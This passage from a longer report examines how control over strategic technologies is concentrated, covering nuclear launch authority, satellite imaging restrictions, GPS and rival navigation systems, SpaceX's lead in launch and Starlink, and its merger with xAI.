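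The need for speed justifies sole presidential authority over only some launches. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that if the United States were considering a first strike, there would usually be time to involve several people. Even under attack, a president could wait, because submarines at sea would probably survive to retaliate. Sole authority over a first strike therefore needs another justification, such as Truman's concern for civilian control.

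### The always/never dilemma

Political scientist Peter Feaver's *Statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (2017) describes two demands on any nuclear arsenal. The weapons must *always* work when the proper authority orders their use, even after a devastating attack, because otherwise an enemy may be tempted to strike first. They must also *never* go off by accident or without authority. Measures that help with one demand often harm the other. A coded lock stops a rogue officer, but it could also stop a loyal one if the only person with the code is dead.

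Rivalry strengthens the case both for centralising control over nuclear weapons and for delegating it. Central control helps guard against accidents and unauthorised launches, which are more likely when an arsenal is on high alert. But a single decision-maker in a known city is an easy target, so a state also has reason to let others fire.

In May 1957 Eisenhower approved guidelines that let commanders use nuclear weapons without a direct order from the president, and over the next three years he revised the detailed instructions. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command among those who received this authority. They could use it if there was no time or no way to reach the president. The instructions also covered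 a large conventional attack, so the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war if Soviet tanks were overwhelming his troops.

According to a 1964 White House summary published by the National Security Archive, senior American commanders could fire nuclear weapons at incoming bombers, or at submarines about to launch missiles, without consulting the president. For anything larger, they had to make every effort to reach him first. If the Soviet Union attacked only American forces overseas, commanders could strike the attacking forces but not Soviet territory.

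Eisenhower worried about these instructions and thought that giving authority to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out". He insisted that senior commanders not pass it down without his approval, and wanted only six or seven of them to read the text. Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement, which almost no voters knew about, and Johnson publicly denied its existence during the 1964 election campaign. Perhaps half a dozen people besides the president could therefore order the use of nuclear weapons under certain conditions.

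Lewis and Tertrais date the end of this broad authority to 1968, although the North American air defence commander kept a narrow version until 1992. The broad authority ended while the Soviet arsenal was growing quickly, so the rival's strength can't be the whole explanation. More survivable submarines and better communications had probably made the authority less necessary. Feaver's 1992 book *Guarding the guardians* divides the period into swings between *assertive* control, in which civilians keep tight control of the weapons, and *delegative* control, in which commanders have more freedom. It places the main shift to delegation in 1953–58 and a return to assertive control in 1959–62. The secret instructions stayed in force after that return, so commanders still had permission to act alone in an emergency while locks were tightening control over weapons in Europe.

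### How other states divide control

The Soviet Union faced the same rivalry, with similar warning times, but seems to have delegated less. The president, defence minister and chief of the General Staff prepared a launch authorisation together, and Russia apparently kept this system. Lewis and Tertrais can't establish whether the other two could block the president. They think it reasonable to believe that the Soviet Union delegated launch authority in advance only through Perimetr, a last-resort system from the 1980s. Officers running Perimetr could order a launch only if leaders had activated it, nuclear weapons had exploded in the country, and all contact with the leadership was lost.

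In Britain, only the prime minister can authorise a nuclear launch, but the submarines have no locks that require a code from outside, so the system relies heavily on trust in their crews. Each new prime minister writes a letter to each of the four submarine commanders, to be opened if Britain's government is destroyed. The options have included telling commanders to retaliate, hold fire, use their own judgement, or place themselves under allied command. During the Cold War, the Royal Air Force's Strike Command also had standing authority to retaliate if nobody in government could be reached.

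The United States and the Soviet Union were both nuclear-armed enemies of China for much of the Cold War, but China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, accepting a slower response for tighter control. Its nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which had seven members when Lewis and Tertrais wrote. Because Xi Jinping was the only civilian among them, Lewis and Tertrais thought he would probably decide alone whether to use nuclear weapons. By early 2026, Xi had removed most of the other members or placed them under investigation. This narrowed the group at the top, apparently because of domestic politics rather than a new foreign threat.

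India and Pakistan are a closer comparison because they are rivals whose missiles could reach each other within minutes. In India, a council of civilian politicians headed by the prime minister authorises any use of nuclear weapons. Pakistan's equivalent body includes the heads of the armed forces, and the military manages the weapons. This difference matches the army's role in each country's politics, which rivalry alone doesn't determine.

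These peacetime arrangements may not last through a war. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, on nuclear command, control and communications, warns that some states may loosen their control as a crisis develops. A state that looks highly centralised today could have many people controlling its weapons in a crisis, when that control matters most.

### Did the bomb enlarge presidential power?

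In *Bomb Power* (2010), the historian Garry Wills argues that the bomb concentrated power in the presidency well beyond the decision to launch, and that the Manhattan Project became a model for the modern presidency. Roosevelt had built a vast enterprise in secret, with money that most of Congress didn't know it was approving. In Wills's account, the need to guard the bomb after the war and be ready to use it at any moment justified a permanent system of secrecy, intelligence agencies and emergency powers under the president.

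Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons let US presidents bypass two checks on war, Congress's constitutional power to declare it and the need for large numbers of citizens willing to fight. She cites Richard Nixon's remark to congressmen that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. Scarry thinks the power to launch nuclear weapons also made presidents less willing to ask Congress for permission to fight conventional wars. Congress has not formally declared war since 1942.

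Other scholars have attributed the growth of presidential power to causes older than nuclear weapons. Arthur Schlesinger's *The Imperial Presidency* (1973) traces presidents' control over decisions about war back to the early republic, and blames its growth on repeated foreign crises and a compliant Congress. Robert Higgs, in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), argues that American government expanded during the world wars and the Depression and never fully shrank back. Lincoln blockaded Southern ports in 1861 before Congress had met, and Roosevelt gave Britain fifty destroyers in 1940 without asking Congress.

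France offers some support for Wills and Scarry. In 1962 it decided to elect its president by popular vote, and Lewis and Tertrais attribute the decision partly to the president's power over nuclear weapons, which seemed to require a stronger mandate. But de Gaulle had already obtained a powerful presidency in 1958, during the Algerian war and before the first French test. Britain is a counterexample. Its prime minister has sole authority over nuclear weapons, yet David Cameron dropped plans to bomb Syria in 2013 after losing a vote in the House of Commons. The bomb clearly gave American presidents a new power and a new reason for secrecy, but the evidence that it caused the decline of Congress's role in ordinary wars is much weaker.

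### Requiring a second decision-maker

Some reformers would require someone besides the president to approve a launch. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in 2018 that the defence secretary certify that a launch order is genuine and the attorney general that it is legal. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill to forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress has declared war and specifically authorised the strike. Either change would let others block a launch without giving them the power to order one.

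The main practical objection to requiring two people to agree before nuclear weapons are used is the always/never dilemma. An enemy could prevent a response by killing or isolating either person, unless each has a successor ready. Exempting retaliation for a nuclear attack would remove most of this problem, though officials would still have to agree on what counts as an attack while the warning was uncertain. A defence secretary whom the president can dismiss might also be a weak check.

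Feaver told the Senate that such proposals raise serious constitutional questions because the president is commander-in-chief, and he advised great caution before legislating. He warned that rigid controls encourage subordinates to invent workarounds their superiors may not know about. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* finds little systematic comparison of the proposals, so it is hard to tell which would stop a reckless order without weakening deterrence.

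## Satellite imaging and navigation

The nuclear powers never sold their warheads, but they eventually sold or gave away many of the capabilities of their spy and navigation satellites. The United States took the first useful photographs from orbit in 1960, and around 2000 it ran the only dependable worldwide navigation system. It lost both monopolies, largely because rivals and some allies did not want to depend on it. It can still stop many people from using American satellites, but by 2026 this seemed to restrict journalists more effectively than a hostile army.

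### How spy satellites led to pictures for sale

In August 1960 a capsule of film from Corona, a secret American programme, parachuted back from orbit with pictures of the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had a working spy satellite by 1962, so the American monopoly lasted about two years. China recovered its first film from orbit in 1975. Because the superpowers found it useful to count each other's missiles, each promised in their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance.

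Also in 1972, NASA launched the first Landsat satellite to survey crops, forests and minerals, and anyone could buy its pictures. Their spatial resolution, the size of the smallest object a viewer can distinguish, was 80 metres, which is enough to see a large field. A large building is visible at 10 metres, and a car at 1 metre.

| Year | Images on sale or newly permitted | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
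| 1972 | First Landsat (United States) | 80 m |
| 1982 | Landsat 4 (United States) | 30 m |
| 1986 | SPOT 1 (France) | 10 m |
| 1987 | Soviet spy satellite images | 5 m |
| 1992 | Russian spy satellite images | 2 m |
| 1994 | New American policy for private satellites | 1 m |
| 1999 | Ikonos (United States) | 0.82 m |

American policy had limited civilian satellites to a resolution of 10 metres since 1978, but the limit did not apply to France, whose SPOT satellite reached that resolution in 1986. Within months, news organisations were publishing its pictures of the wrecked reactor at Chernobyl. The Soviet Union began selling sharper images the next year, and in 1988 the Reagan administration dropped the limit.

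Congress tried to transfer Landsat to a private company with a 1984 law. It replaced that law in 1992 with one that set up a procedure for licensing private satellites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite*. President Clinton's Presidential Decision Directive 23 of March 1994 then allowed American companies to sell 1-metre images, twice as sharp as Russia's. One of those companies, Space Imaging, launched Ikonos in September 1999.

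Washington relaxed its rules each time foreigners offered something better, which suggests that competition pushed it to license its own companies. It was also under pressure from the makers of American spy satellites, who needed new customers as defence budgets fell after the Cold War. But in one case Congress wrote the link to foreign competition into law. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment of 1996 forbids American companies to sell images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign sources. In 2020 the government eased the resulting limit from 2 metres to 0.4. By then, according to KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking website, the government had acknowledged that twelve companies in eight countries already offered better resolution.

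### Licences, purchases and requests

Licensing gave the government some control over a trade that would otherwise have gone to foreign companies. Every American operator of imaging satellites needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. A licence condition known as *shutter control* lets the government order the company to withhold images for national security reasons. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) explains that such an order is hard to challenge as press censorship because it applies to a satellite company, not a newspaper. The Congressional Research Service still expected a lawsuit if the government used this power. As of May 2026, the government had never formally done so.

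In 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the government avoided the legal question by buying exclusive rights to all Ikonos images of the country. The Pentagon's mapping agency paid about $1.9 million a month. This worked because no other commercial satellite could photograph Afghanistan at such high resolution. France helped by barring the sale of SPOT images of the war zone. SPOT's operator had also stopped selling images of the Gulf after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. As with nuclear exports, a few suppliers who agreed with one another could keep a technology from everyone else.

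The government also had influence as a customer. The Congressional Research Service reported in January 2002 that the American industry had not turned a profit and still depended largely on federal purchases. A company in that position has good reason to grant a government request that it could legally refuse.

New rules in 2020 narrowed the government's formal powers, partly because foreign satellites could supply much of the same data. They also included an assurance that any restriction would apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". The government's request in 2026 was much broader.

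### The Middle East restrictions of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Planet Labs, a Californian company whose more than 200 satellites photograph most of the world's land every day, then restricted its images in three steps:

1. On 6 March it delayed new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours.
2. Around 10 March it lengthened the delay to 14 days, as Arana (2026), in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, reported. The delay now also covered all of Iran and nearby allied bases.
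3. On 4 April it began to withhold images indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March. It would release individual pictures only for urgent needs or in the public interest.

Planet said the two delays were its own decision, made after consulting experts inside and outside the government. The indefinite halt followed a request from the US government. Planet said all satellite imagery providers had received the same request (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*).

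Planet's main American competitor, Vantor (formerly Maxar), said that the government had not contacted it. Vantor told Shakil that it had for years reserved the right to tighten access during conflicts and was now doing so in parts of the Middle East. Its controls can limit who orders new pictures, or buys existing ones, of places where American and allied forces are operating or where adversaries are attacking. Perhaps nobody needed to ask Vantor because its own rules already imposed most of the restrictions the government wanted. The US government is also these companies' largest customer, as the analyst Ollie Ballinger pointed out in a *New York Times* opinion piece. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarises the piece.

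The restriction has eased but not clearly ended. In early July, after almost four months, Planet reopened its archive of images taken since 9 March. The archive contained about 250,000 images, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). In late November, Militarnyi described access to Planet's Middle East images as only partially restored. The restrictions had also covered Gaza and Lebanon, and Abdel-Ghani notes in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) that they extended to areas where no American forces are officially stationed.

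Foreign suppliers replaced much of the missing American imagery. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the same places. Iran was probably the least affected by the loss of American images. It had its own satellite images, and in 2024 it had acquired a satellite that a Chinese company built and launched. Several news outlets reported that it also received targeting data from Russia and images from China. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying Iran. Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company.

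Journalists could also find substitutes, but these were slower and less complete. Airbus in France charged a few hundred dollars for a single high-resolution image, and the European Copernicus satellites provided coarser ones for free. Reporters at *The Washington Post* checked pictures that Iran had published against Copernicus images and older ones from Planet. They identified 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than the public had known.

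None of these sources matched Planet's daily coverage, which matters most in the first days after an attack. Soon after the war began, journalists used satellite images and videos to conclude that an American missile had probably hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing about 175 people. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports that President Trump denied American involvement, but a US military investigation later concluded that the United States was responsible.

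Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thinks a two-week delay was enough to stop Iran from using the pictures to target troops. He guesses that the government wanted the indefinite halt because the pictures were embarrassing. If so, a power created to keep information from foreign enemies mainly kept it from Americans. The government has not explained its reasons, so Lair's guess is hard to check.

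Using the veto also gives customers a reason to leave. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images that the US government had bought. Vantor and similar companies then saw more interest from governments wanting their own imaging systems. The National (2026) reports that a leaked State Department memo warned allies against relying on Chinese satellite services because this could expose sensitive information to Beijing. An ally worried about both losing access to US images and exposing information to China has a strong case for buying its own satellite.

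### Why GPS acquired rivals

The US armed forces run the Global Positioning System (GPS), which reached full operation in 1995. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver works out its distance from a satellite from how long the signal took to arrive. It needs three satellites to fix its position and a fourth to correct its own clock. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so an error of 100 billionths of a second in a satellite's clock makes the satellite seem 30 metres nearer or farther than it is.

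The United States used this sensitivity to keep the best service for itself. From 1990, under a policy called Selective Availability, the satellites broadcast slightly false times. Military receivers could remove the errors, but civilian ones were accurate only to about 100 metres. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army had too few military receivers and gave its soldiers civilian ones, so the government had to turn the errors off. Later the government paid to correct errors it was itself adding, when the US Coast Guard set up radio stations at known locations that measured the errors and broadcast corrections to ships.

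President Clinton ended Selective Availability in May 2000, and civilian GPS accuracy improved roughly tenfold overnight. He hoped to make GPS the world standard, and said the United States could now deny the signal in a particular region when its security was at risk. The change reassured civilian users more than foreign governments, which still depended on a signal the Pentagon could withhold.

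The European Union built Galileo, its own satellite navigation system. In December 2001 the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, warned NATO defence ministers in a letter that Galileo's signals could interfere with military GPS. President Jacques Chirac of France said that without Galileo, Europeans risked becoming vassals. The first services began in 2016. By 2020 the programme had cost about €10 billion, roughly three times the original estimate, and taxpayers paid nearly all of it after a plan to share the cost with industry collapsed in 2007.

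China's relationship with the United States was more hostile. A retired Chinese officer has said that the army lost track of two missiles it fired near Taiwan in 1996 and suspected the United States of cutting off GPS. Nobody has confirmed this, but the suspicion alone may have persuaded the government not to rely on GPS for its next missiles. China joined Galileo as a partner in 2003, but the Europeans kept it out of the secure parts of the project. China completed its own worldwide system, BeiDou, in 2020, at a cost that press reports put at around $10 billion.

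Russia already had GLONASS, which the Soviet Union had begun launching in 1982. It reached its full 24 satellites around the start of 1996, but they lasted only about three years each and Russia couldn't afford to replace them. By 2001 only six or seven still worked. The government then spent roughly $5 billion over ten years to restore the system, which regained global coverage in 2011.

| Year | Worldwide navigation systems | HHI if each counts equally |
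|---|---|---|
| 1996 | GPS, GLONASS | 5,000 |
| 2001 | GPS | 10,000 |
| 2011 | GPS, GLONASS | 5,000 |
| 2020 | GPS, GLONASS, Galileo, BeiDou | 2,500 |

Control over satellite navigation was most concentrated after a decade of weak rivalry, and became less concentrated as distrust between the great powers returned. This is the opposite of what one would expect if competition concentrated control. Russia's finances complicate the comparison, since it was also poor in the 1990s and had oil money afterwards. The European case is better evidence that distrust matters, because the EU built Galileo when it could have kept using GPS for free.

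Rivalry gave civilians everywhere a better service, although three new or restored systems that do much the same job as GPS may look as wasteful as Jervis's two railways. A phone that can receive all four finds its position faster and more reliably than it would with GPS alone, especially between tall buildings.

### What each system's owner can deny

Each owner of a satellite navigation system broadcasts open signals for everyone and encrypted ones, which are harder to jam or imitate, for users it approves. Britain helped pay for and build Galileo, but when it left the EU it lost its role in the secure work and its assured access to the encrypted service. The government considered building a British system for £3 billion to £5 billion but dropped the idea in 2020. China, by contrast, has reportedly given Pakistan's armed forces access to BeiDou's restricted signal.

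An owner could also degrade or switch off its open signal, but this threat is much weaker than it was. A phone would use the other three systems, and the United States decided in 2007 to build its newer GPS satellites without Selective Availability equipment. The threat remains serious for an army whose weapons can receive signals from only one foreign system.

Jamming is now a more useful way to deny access to satellite navigation than controlling the satellites. Navigation signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground, so a small transmitter can drown them out over a wide area. In a 2004 agreement with the United States, the EU changed the design of Galileo's open signal so that American forces could jam it in a war zone without also jamming their own military GPS signal. The United States therefore kept the ability to block Galileo's open signal locally, even though Europe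 owns the system.

States without navigation satellites can also jam signals. In spring 2024, Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for a month because of interference that Estonia blamed on Russia. The number of parties able to block navigation systems grew along with the number of systems. However, a jammer works only within its range, while Selective Availability affected the whole world.

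### How many states are independent

Three states and the EU can each provide satellite navigation worldwide. India may count as a fifth provider within its own region. Indian officials say that the United States refused to share GPS data during the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan, and India later built a seven-satellite system called NavIC. By 2025, atomic clock failures had left NavIC with only four satellites usable for positioning, the minimum needed to calculate a position. Japan's navigation satellites mainly improve GPS over East Asia.

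Many more states can take pictures from orbit. About ten have launched an imaging satellite on their own rocket, counting France for its share in Europe's rockets and assuming that North Korea's 2023 spy satellite worked. Several dozen own at least one imaging satellite, often bought abroad. Morocco, for example, has two high-resolution satellites that French companies built and launched.

These counts give very unequal holders the same weight. A single satellite may pass over a given place only every few days, while Planet's fleet does so daily. The EU counts as one holder of Galileo, but no member government can decide alone what the system does. Company-owned satellites are even harder to assign to a holder, because in 2026 the US government got Planet to withhold its images without owning the satellites or giving a formal order.

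Counting owners also leaves out states that buy access. Germany's interior ministry has signed a contract for satellite tasking, which lets German officials choose what the satellites photograph. Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract for Exclusive Access* (2026) describes this tasking as exclusive and dedicated. The data will be stored on European servers, so an American request could hardly take back old pictures but might still interrupt new ones. Ukraine had spread this risk before the United States suspended its access in 2025. In 2022 a Ukrainian charity bought the use of a radar satellite from the Finnish company Iceye. The satellite could see through cloud and at night, and Washington did not control it.

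## Satellite launch and broadband

Ownership of imaging and navigation satellites spread, but satellite launch and satellite internet became concentrated in one company, SpaceX. Founded by Elon Musk in 2002, SpaceX put about four-fifths of the world's payload mass into orbit in 2025 and owns about two-thirds of all working satellites. It entered the market because the US government wanted more competition, but public contracts, reusable rockets and the company's own demand for launches explain more of its lead than competition does.

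### The size of the lead

At the start of 2019 there were fewer than 2,000 active satellites, and no operator had more than about a tenth of them. By June 2026 there were 15,711, and 66% belonged to Starlink, SpaceX's internet network. Space Daily's *At the start of 2019, fewer than 2,000 active satellites circled Earth* (2026) traces these figures to Look Up, a French company that tracks satellites with its own radars. The table adds Look Up's counts from Marchand's *Ten Thousand active satellites now orbiting Earth* (2024) and from two ATC Network press releases, *Look Up and Le Point unveil their first exclusive Space Barometer* (2025) and *Nearly 17,000 active satellites now orbit the Earth*.

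| Date | Active satellites | Starlink | All others | Starlink's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2019 | under 2,000 | 0 | under 2,000 | 0% |
| June 2024 | 10,019 | 6,646 | 3,373 | 66% |
| October 2025 | 13,026 | 8,366 | 4,660 | 64% |
| June 2026 | 15,711 | 10,365 | 5,346 | 66% |
| September 2026 | 16,819 | 11,041 | 5,778 | 66% |

Starlink's share alone gives an HHI of at least 4,300. Nearly all of this concentration happened between 2019 and 2024. Since then, Starlink has grown by 66% and all other fleets together by 71%, so its share has stayed level while its lead has widened by about 2,000 satellites.

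Other catalogues broadly agree. CelesTrak, a non-profit tracker, put Starlink at 66% of active satellites in low orbit in October 2025, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk now controls two thirds of satellites as 10,000th Starlink launches* (2025). The main difficulty is deciding which satellites count as active. Orbital Radar's *How Many Starlink Satellites Are in Orbit?* listed 9,810 on station in November 2026 and another 1,188 still climbing to their orbits, for a total close to Look Up's figure.

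SpaceX also dominates launch. Its Falcon 9 rocket flew 165 times in 2025, about 85% of American orbital launches and nearly twice China's total, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9 rockets into orbit in 2025* (2026). SpaceX reports in its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, that it has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023. An outside tally, Kadoa's *SpaceX Launches More Mass to Orbit Than the Rest of the World* (2026), puts the company's 2025 total at 2,330 tonnes, or 81%, against 537 tonnes for everyone else.

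These shares overstate how much business SpaceX wins from other customers, because 122 of its launches in 2025 carried its own Starlink satellites. Excluding those, SpaceX made 43 Falcon 9 launches, a little over a fifth of the world's remaining total. It is much more dominant among American government customers. That year it flew 11 of their 12 large national security missions and all five NASA missions to the International Space Station.

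### How SpaceX got ahead

In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin merged their rocket businesses into United Launch Alliance (ULA), which became the only company launching large American military satellites. That year NASA, which planned to retire the Space Shuttle, began paying companies to develop spacecraft that could supply the space station. SpaceX eventually received about $400 million from this programme. In December 2008, when three failed launches had brought the company close to bankruptcy, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract for 12 cargo flights. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 for the right to compete with ULA, and the Air Force approved its rocket for military launches the next year.

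Up to this point, competition had made launch less concentrated by ending a monopoly. NASA also tried to keep two suppliers. In 2014 it awarded Boeing $4.2 billion and SpaceX $2.6 billion to build capsules for astronauts. SpaceX first carried a crew in 2020. Boeing's first crewed flight, in 2024, had so many faults that NASA brought the astronauts home in a SpaceX capsule.

SpaceX next began reusing the booster, or first stage, which accounts for most of the cost of building a Falcon 9. The company landed one in December 2015, was routinely reusing them by 2017, and by March 2026 had reused one 34 times. In its prospectus, SpaceX credits reuse with cutting the cost of reaching orbit by about 85% from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram. But it also gives the same 85% reduction for the first Falcon 9 in 2010, years before any booster landed, so cheaper design and manufacturing must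 explain much of the saving. Reuse probably mattered more because it let SpaceX launch far more often and keep the further savings.

A reusable rocket is worth developing only if there is enough for it to carry. Alain Charmeau, who ran Europe's main rocket maker, said in 2018 that if Europe had ten launches a year and a rocket that could fly ten times, his factory would build one rocket and then have nothing to do. SpaceX solved this problem by creating its own demand for launches with Starlink, which it launched 63 times in 2023, 89 times in 2024 and 122 times in 2025.

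Starlink gets these launches at cost. SpaceX records no payment from its satellite business to its launch business, and adds the cost of each launch to the value of the satellites. Outside estimates collected by the blog Live in the Future put that cost at $15 million to $28 million, while other customers pay about $70 million. At $20 million each, the 122 launches of 2025 would have cost $2.4 billion. A rival paying full price for the same number would have spent $8.5 billion. That $6.1 billion difference is larger than the $4.4 billion operating profit that SpaceX's satellite internet business made that year. The estimates are rough, however, and such a large buyer would surely get a discount.

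That profit pays for more rockets and satellites. In 2025 the launch business lost $657 million after spending $3 billion developing Starship, a much larger rocket that SpaceX intends to be fully reusable. Launch and satellite internet together earned about $7.8 billion before depreciation and some other costs, and spent $8 billion on equipment, so they roughly financed their own growth. SpaceX calls the result a "compounding competitive advantage", which is close to what economists call increasing dominance.

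Some of Starlink's rivals have to buy launches from SpaceX. OneWeb, a European-owned network, turned to SpaceX in 2022 after Russia stopped launching its satellites. Amazon had booked up to 83 launches with three other companies, but their new rockets were late, so it also bought Falcon 9 launches. In 2024 even the EU paid SpaceX to launch four satellites for Galileo, the navigation system it had built to avoid depending on the United States. SpaceX has not refused to launch its competitors' satellites, but it could, which gives it a potential chokepoint.

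The US government faces a similar risk. During a quarrel with President Trump in June 2025, Musk announced that SpaceX would retire its Dragon capsule, then the only dependable American spacecraft NASA had for taking astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours.

### What competition contributed

Competition between firms opened the market, but it did not make SpaceX's large lead inevitable. SpaceX might not have survived 2008 without NASA's money, and its later lead owes much to economies of scale. A launch company with its own large satellite network can spread the cost of factories, launch pads and engineers over many more flights than one that relies on outside customers. Management choices also contributed, since ULA and the European rocket makers had more experience than SpaceX but decided not to develop a reusable booster when it did.

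Rivalry between states seems to have increased concentration among suppliers to the West while preserving at least one other holder of these technologies in the world as a whole. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Congress restricted military use of the Russian engines that powered ULA's main rocket. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 took its Soyuz rocket off the Western market, and American export rules already kept most Western satellites off Chinese rockets. Each of these steps left Western customers with fewer alternatives to SpaceX. But the same hostility gives China a reason to build its own rockets and networks, however cheap SpaceX becomes.

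### Starlink in the war in Ukraine

Two days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Musk for Starlink, and Musk switched the service on within hours. Ukraine's army came to depend on it for communications and controlling drones, but SpaceX still owned the network and could decide where and how the service worked.

The clearest cases are those SpaceX acknowledged. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones, because it had never intended Starlink as a weapon. In early 2026 SpaceX acted against Russian troops, who had obtained terminals through intermediaries and mounted some on attack drones. It worked with Ukraine's government to block every terminal in the country that was not on an approved list. Russian units lost their connections and Ukraine regained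 some ground soon afterwards, though it is unclear how much the cut-off contributed.

Two decisions from 2022 are less certain:

- **Crimea:** Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk first reported that he had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast as Ukrainian drone boats approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it. Isaacson accepted the correction. Both versions agree that Ukraine wanted coverage for the attack and that Musk denied it.
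- **Kherson:** Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a shutdown over parts of southern Ukraine during a counter-offensive in late September 2022. Its sources said that at least 100 terminals went dark and that an attempt to surround Russian troops stalled. A SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong.

In the Middle East in 2026, a government got companies to withhold satellite images, but in Crimea one businessman refused a service to an army at war without any government ordering him to. Since that refusal, the Pentagon has tried to make access more dependable by signing a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine in 2023 and buying Starshield, a separate network for the US government. According to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026), Starshield satellites can also track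 targets and carry out reconnaissance. These arrangements protect US access better than Ukraine's, which still depends on decisions made in the United States.

### Rival networks and the future of the lead

Fear of this dependence has encouraged other governments to pay for alternatives, but none is close to Starlink's size. The table draws on figures from Look Up, Critical Comms' *Orbital traffic surges, as 13,000 active satellites recorded* (2025) and the tracker Orbital Radar, and on the operators' published plans.

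| Network | Backer | Satellites in orbit | Planned size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | SpaceX | 11,041 (September 2026) | Still growing |
| OneWeb | Eutelsat, France | 651 (September 2026) | First network complete |
| Amazon Leo | Amazon | 388 (2026) | 3,232 |
| Qianfan | Shanghai's city government | 90 (October 2025) | Up to 14,000 |
| Guowang | Chinese central government | 57 (October 2025) | About 13,000 |
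| IRIS² | European Union | None | About 290 |

Amazon's American licence originally required it to have half its satellites in orbit by July 2026, and in January it asked for two more years. The EU signed a €10.6 billion contract for IRIS² in 2024, but does not expect full service until about 2030. China's total number of active satellites rose by 298 in the year to September 2026, so its two largest internet networks probably still have only a few hundred between them. Starlink grew by 2,774 satellites over the same period.

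Larry Press, a professor of information systems, expects the gap between Starlink and its rivals to narrow. In *Starlink and the Seven Dwarfs*, published on CircleID, he compares Starlink to IBM, which dominated computing in the 1960s and later lost that position. He argues that Starlink and its rivals can all survive because some countries will buy only from the West and others only from China, so none of them faces full worldwide competition.

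There are already signs of a slowdown. The average Starlink subscriber's monthly payment fell from $99 in 2023 to $66 in early 2026, partly because the company expanded into poorer countries. SpaceX had launched 1,683 tonnes by mid-November 2026, according to Kadoa's tally, a pace that would bring the year's total to about 1,900 tonnes. The annual total had risen every year from 2019 to 2025. In November 2025 Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, landed a booster from an orbital launch, almost ten years after SpaceX first did.

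SpaceX must also keep launching satellites to hold its lead. Starlink satellites last about five years, so maintaining a fleet of 11,000 means replacing about 2,200 a year. A nuclear arsenal, by comparison, lasts for decades. If SpaceX lost its advantage in launch, its share of satellites could fall within a few years.

Starship could restore or extend that advantage. SpaceX expects one flight to carry up to 60 of its next satellites and add twenty times as much network capacity as a Falcon 9 launch. The company planned to begin these flights in the second half of 2026, but its rockets have often run late.

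If Amazon completed its network and every other fleet stayed the same size, Starlink would still have 56% of active satellites. If Qianfan also reached 14,000 satellites, Starlink's share would drop to about a third. Starlink's lead in satellites therefore looks temporary if China carries out its plans, but Western customers might still have only two or three suppliers.

### The merger with xAI

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, which had bought the social network X in March 2025, according to the blog post *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). The deal combined the leading launch company, the largest satellite network and a developer of frontier AI models.

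The merger changed no market share in launch, satellite internet or AI, so it did not affect the HHI for any of these markets. Musk already controlled both companies, so the merger also changed less about who was in charge than it might seem. After the share sale he was due to hold about 82% of the merged company's votes, enough to choose most of its board.

The larger change is in what Starlink's profits can pay for, now that SpaceX is spending heavily on AI. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that AI took $7.72 billion of the $10.1 billion SpaceX spent on equipment and buildings in the first quarter of 2026. Starlink and related services made about $1.2 billion in operating profit that quarter. At this rate, AI could drain money from the satellite business as easily as benefit from it. Jewett's (2026) *Starlink Growth Slows as AI Takes the Lead at SpaceX* reports that by October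 the AI division had overtaken Starlink in the company's quarterly results.

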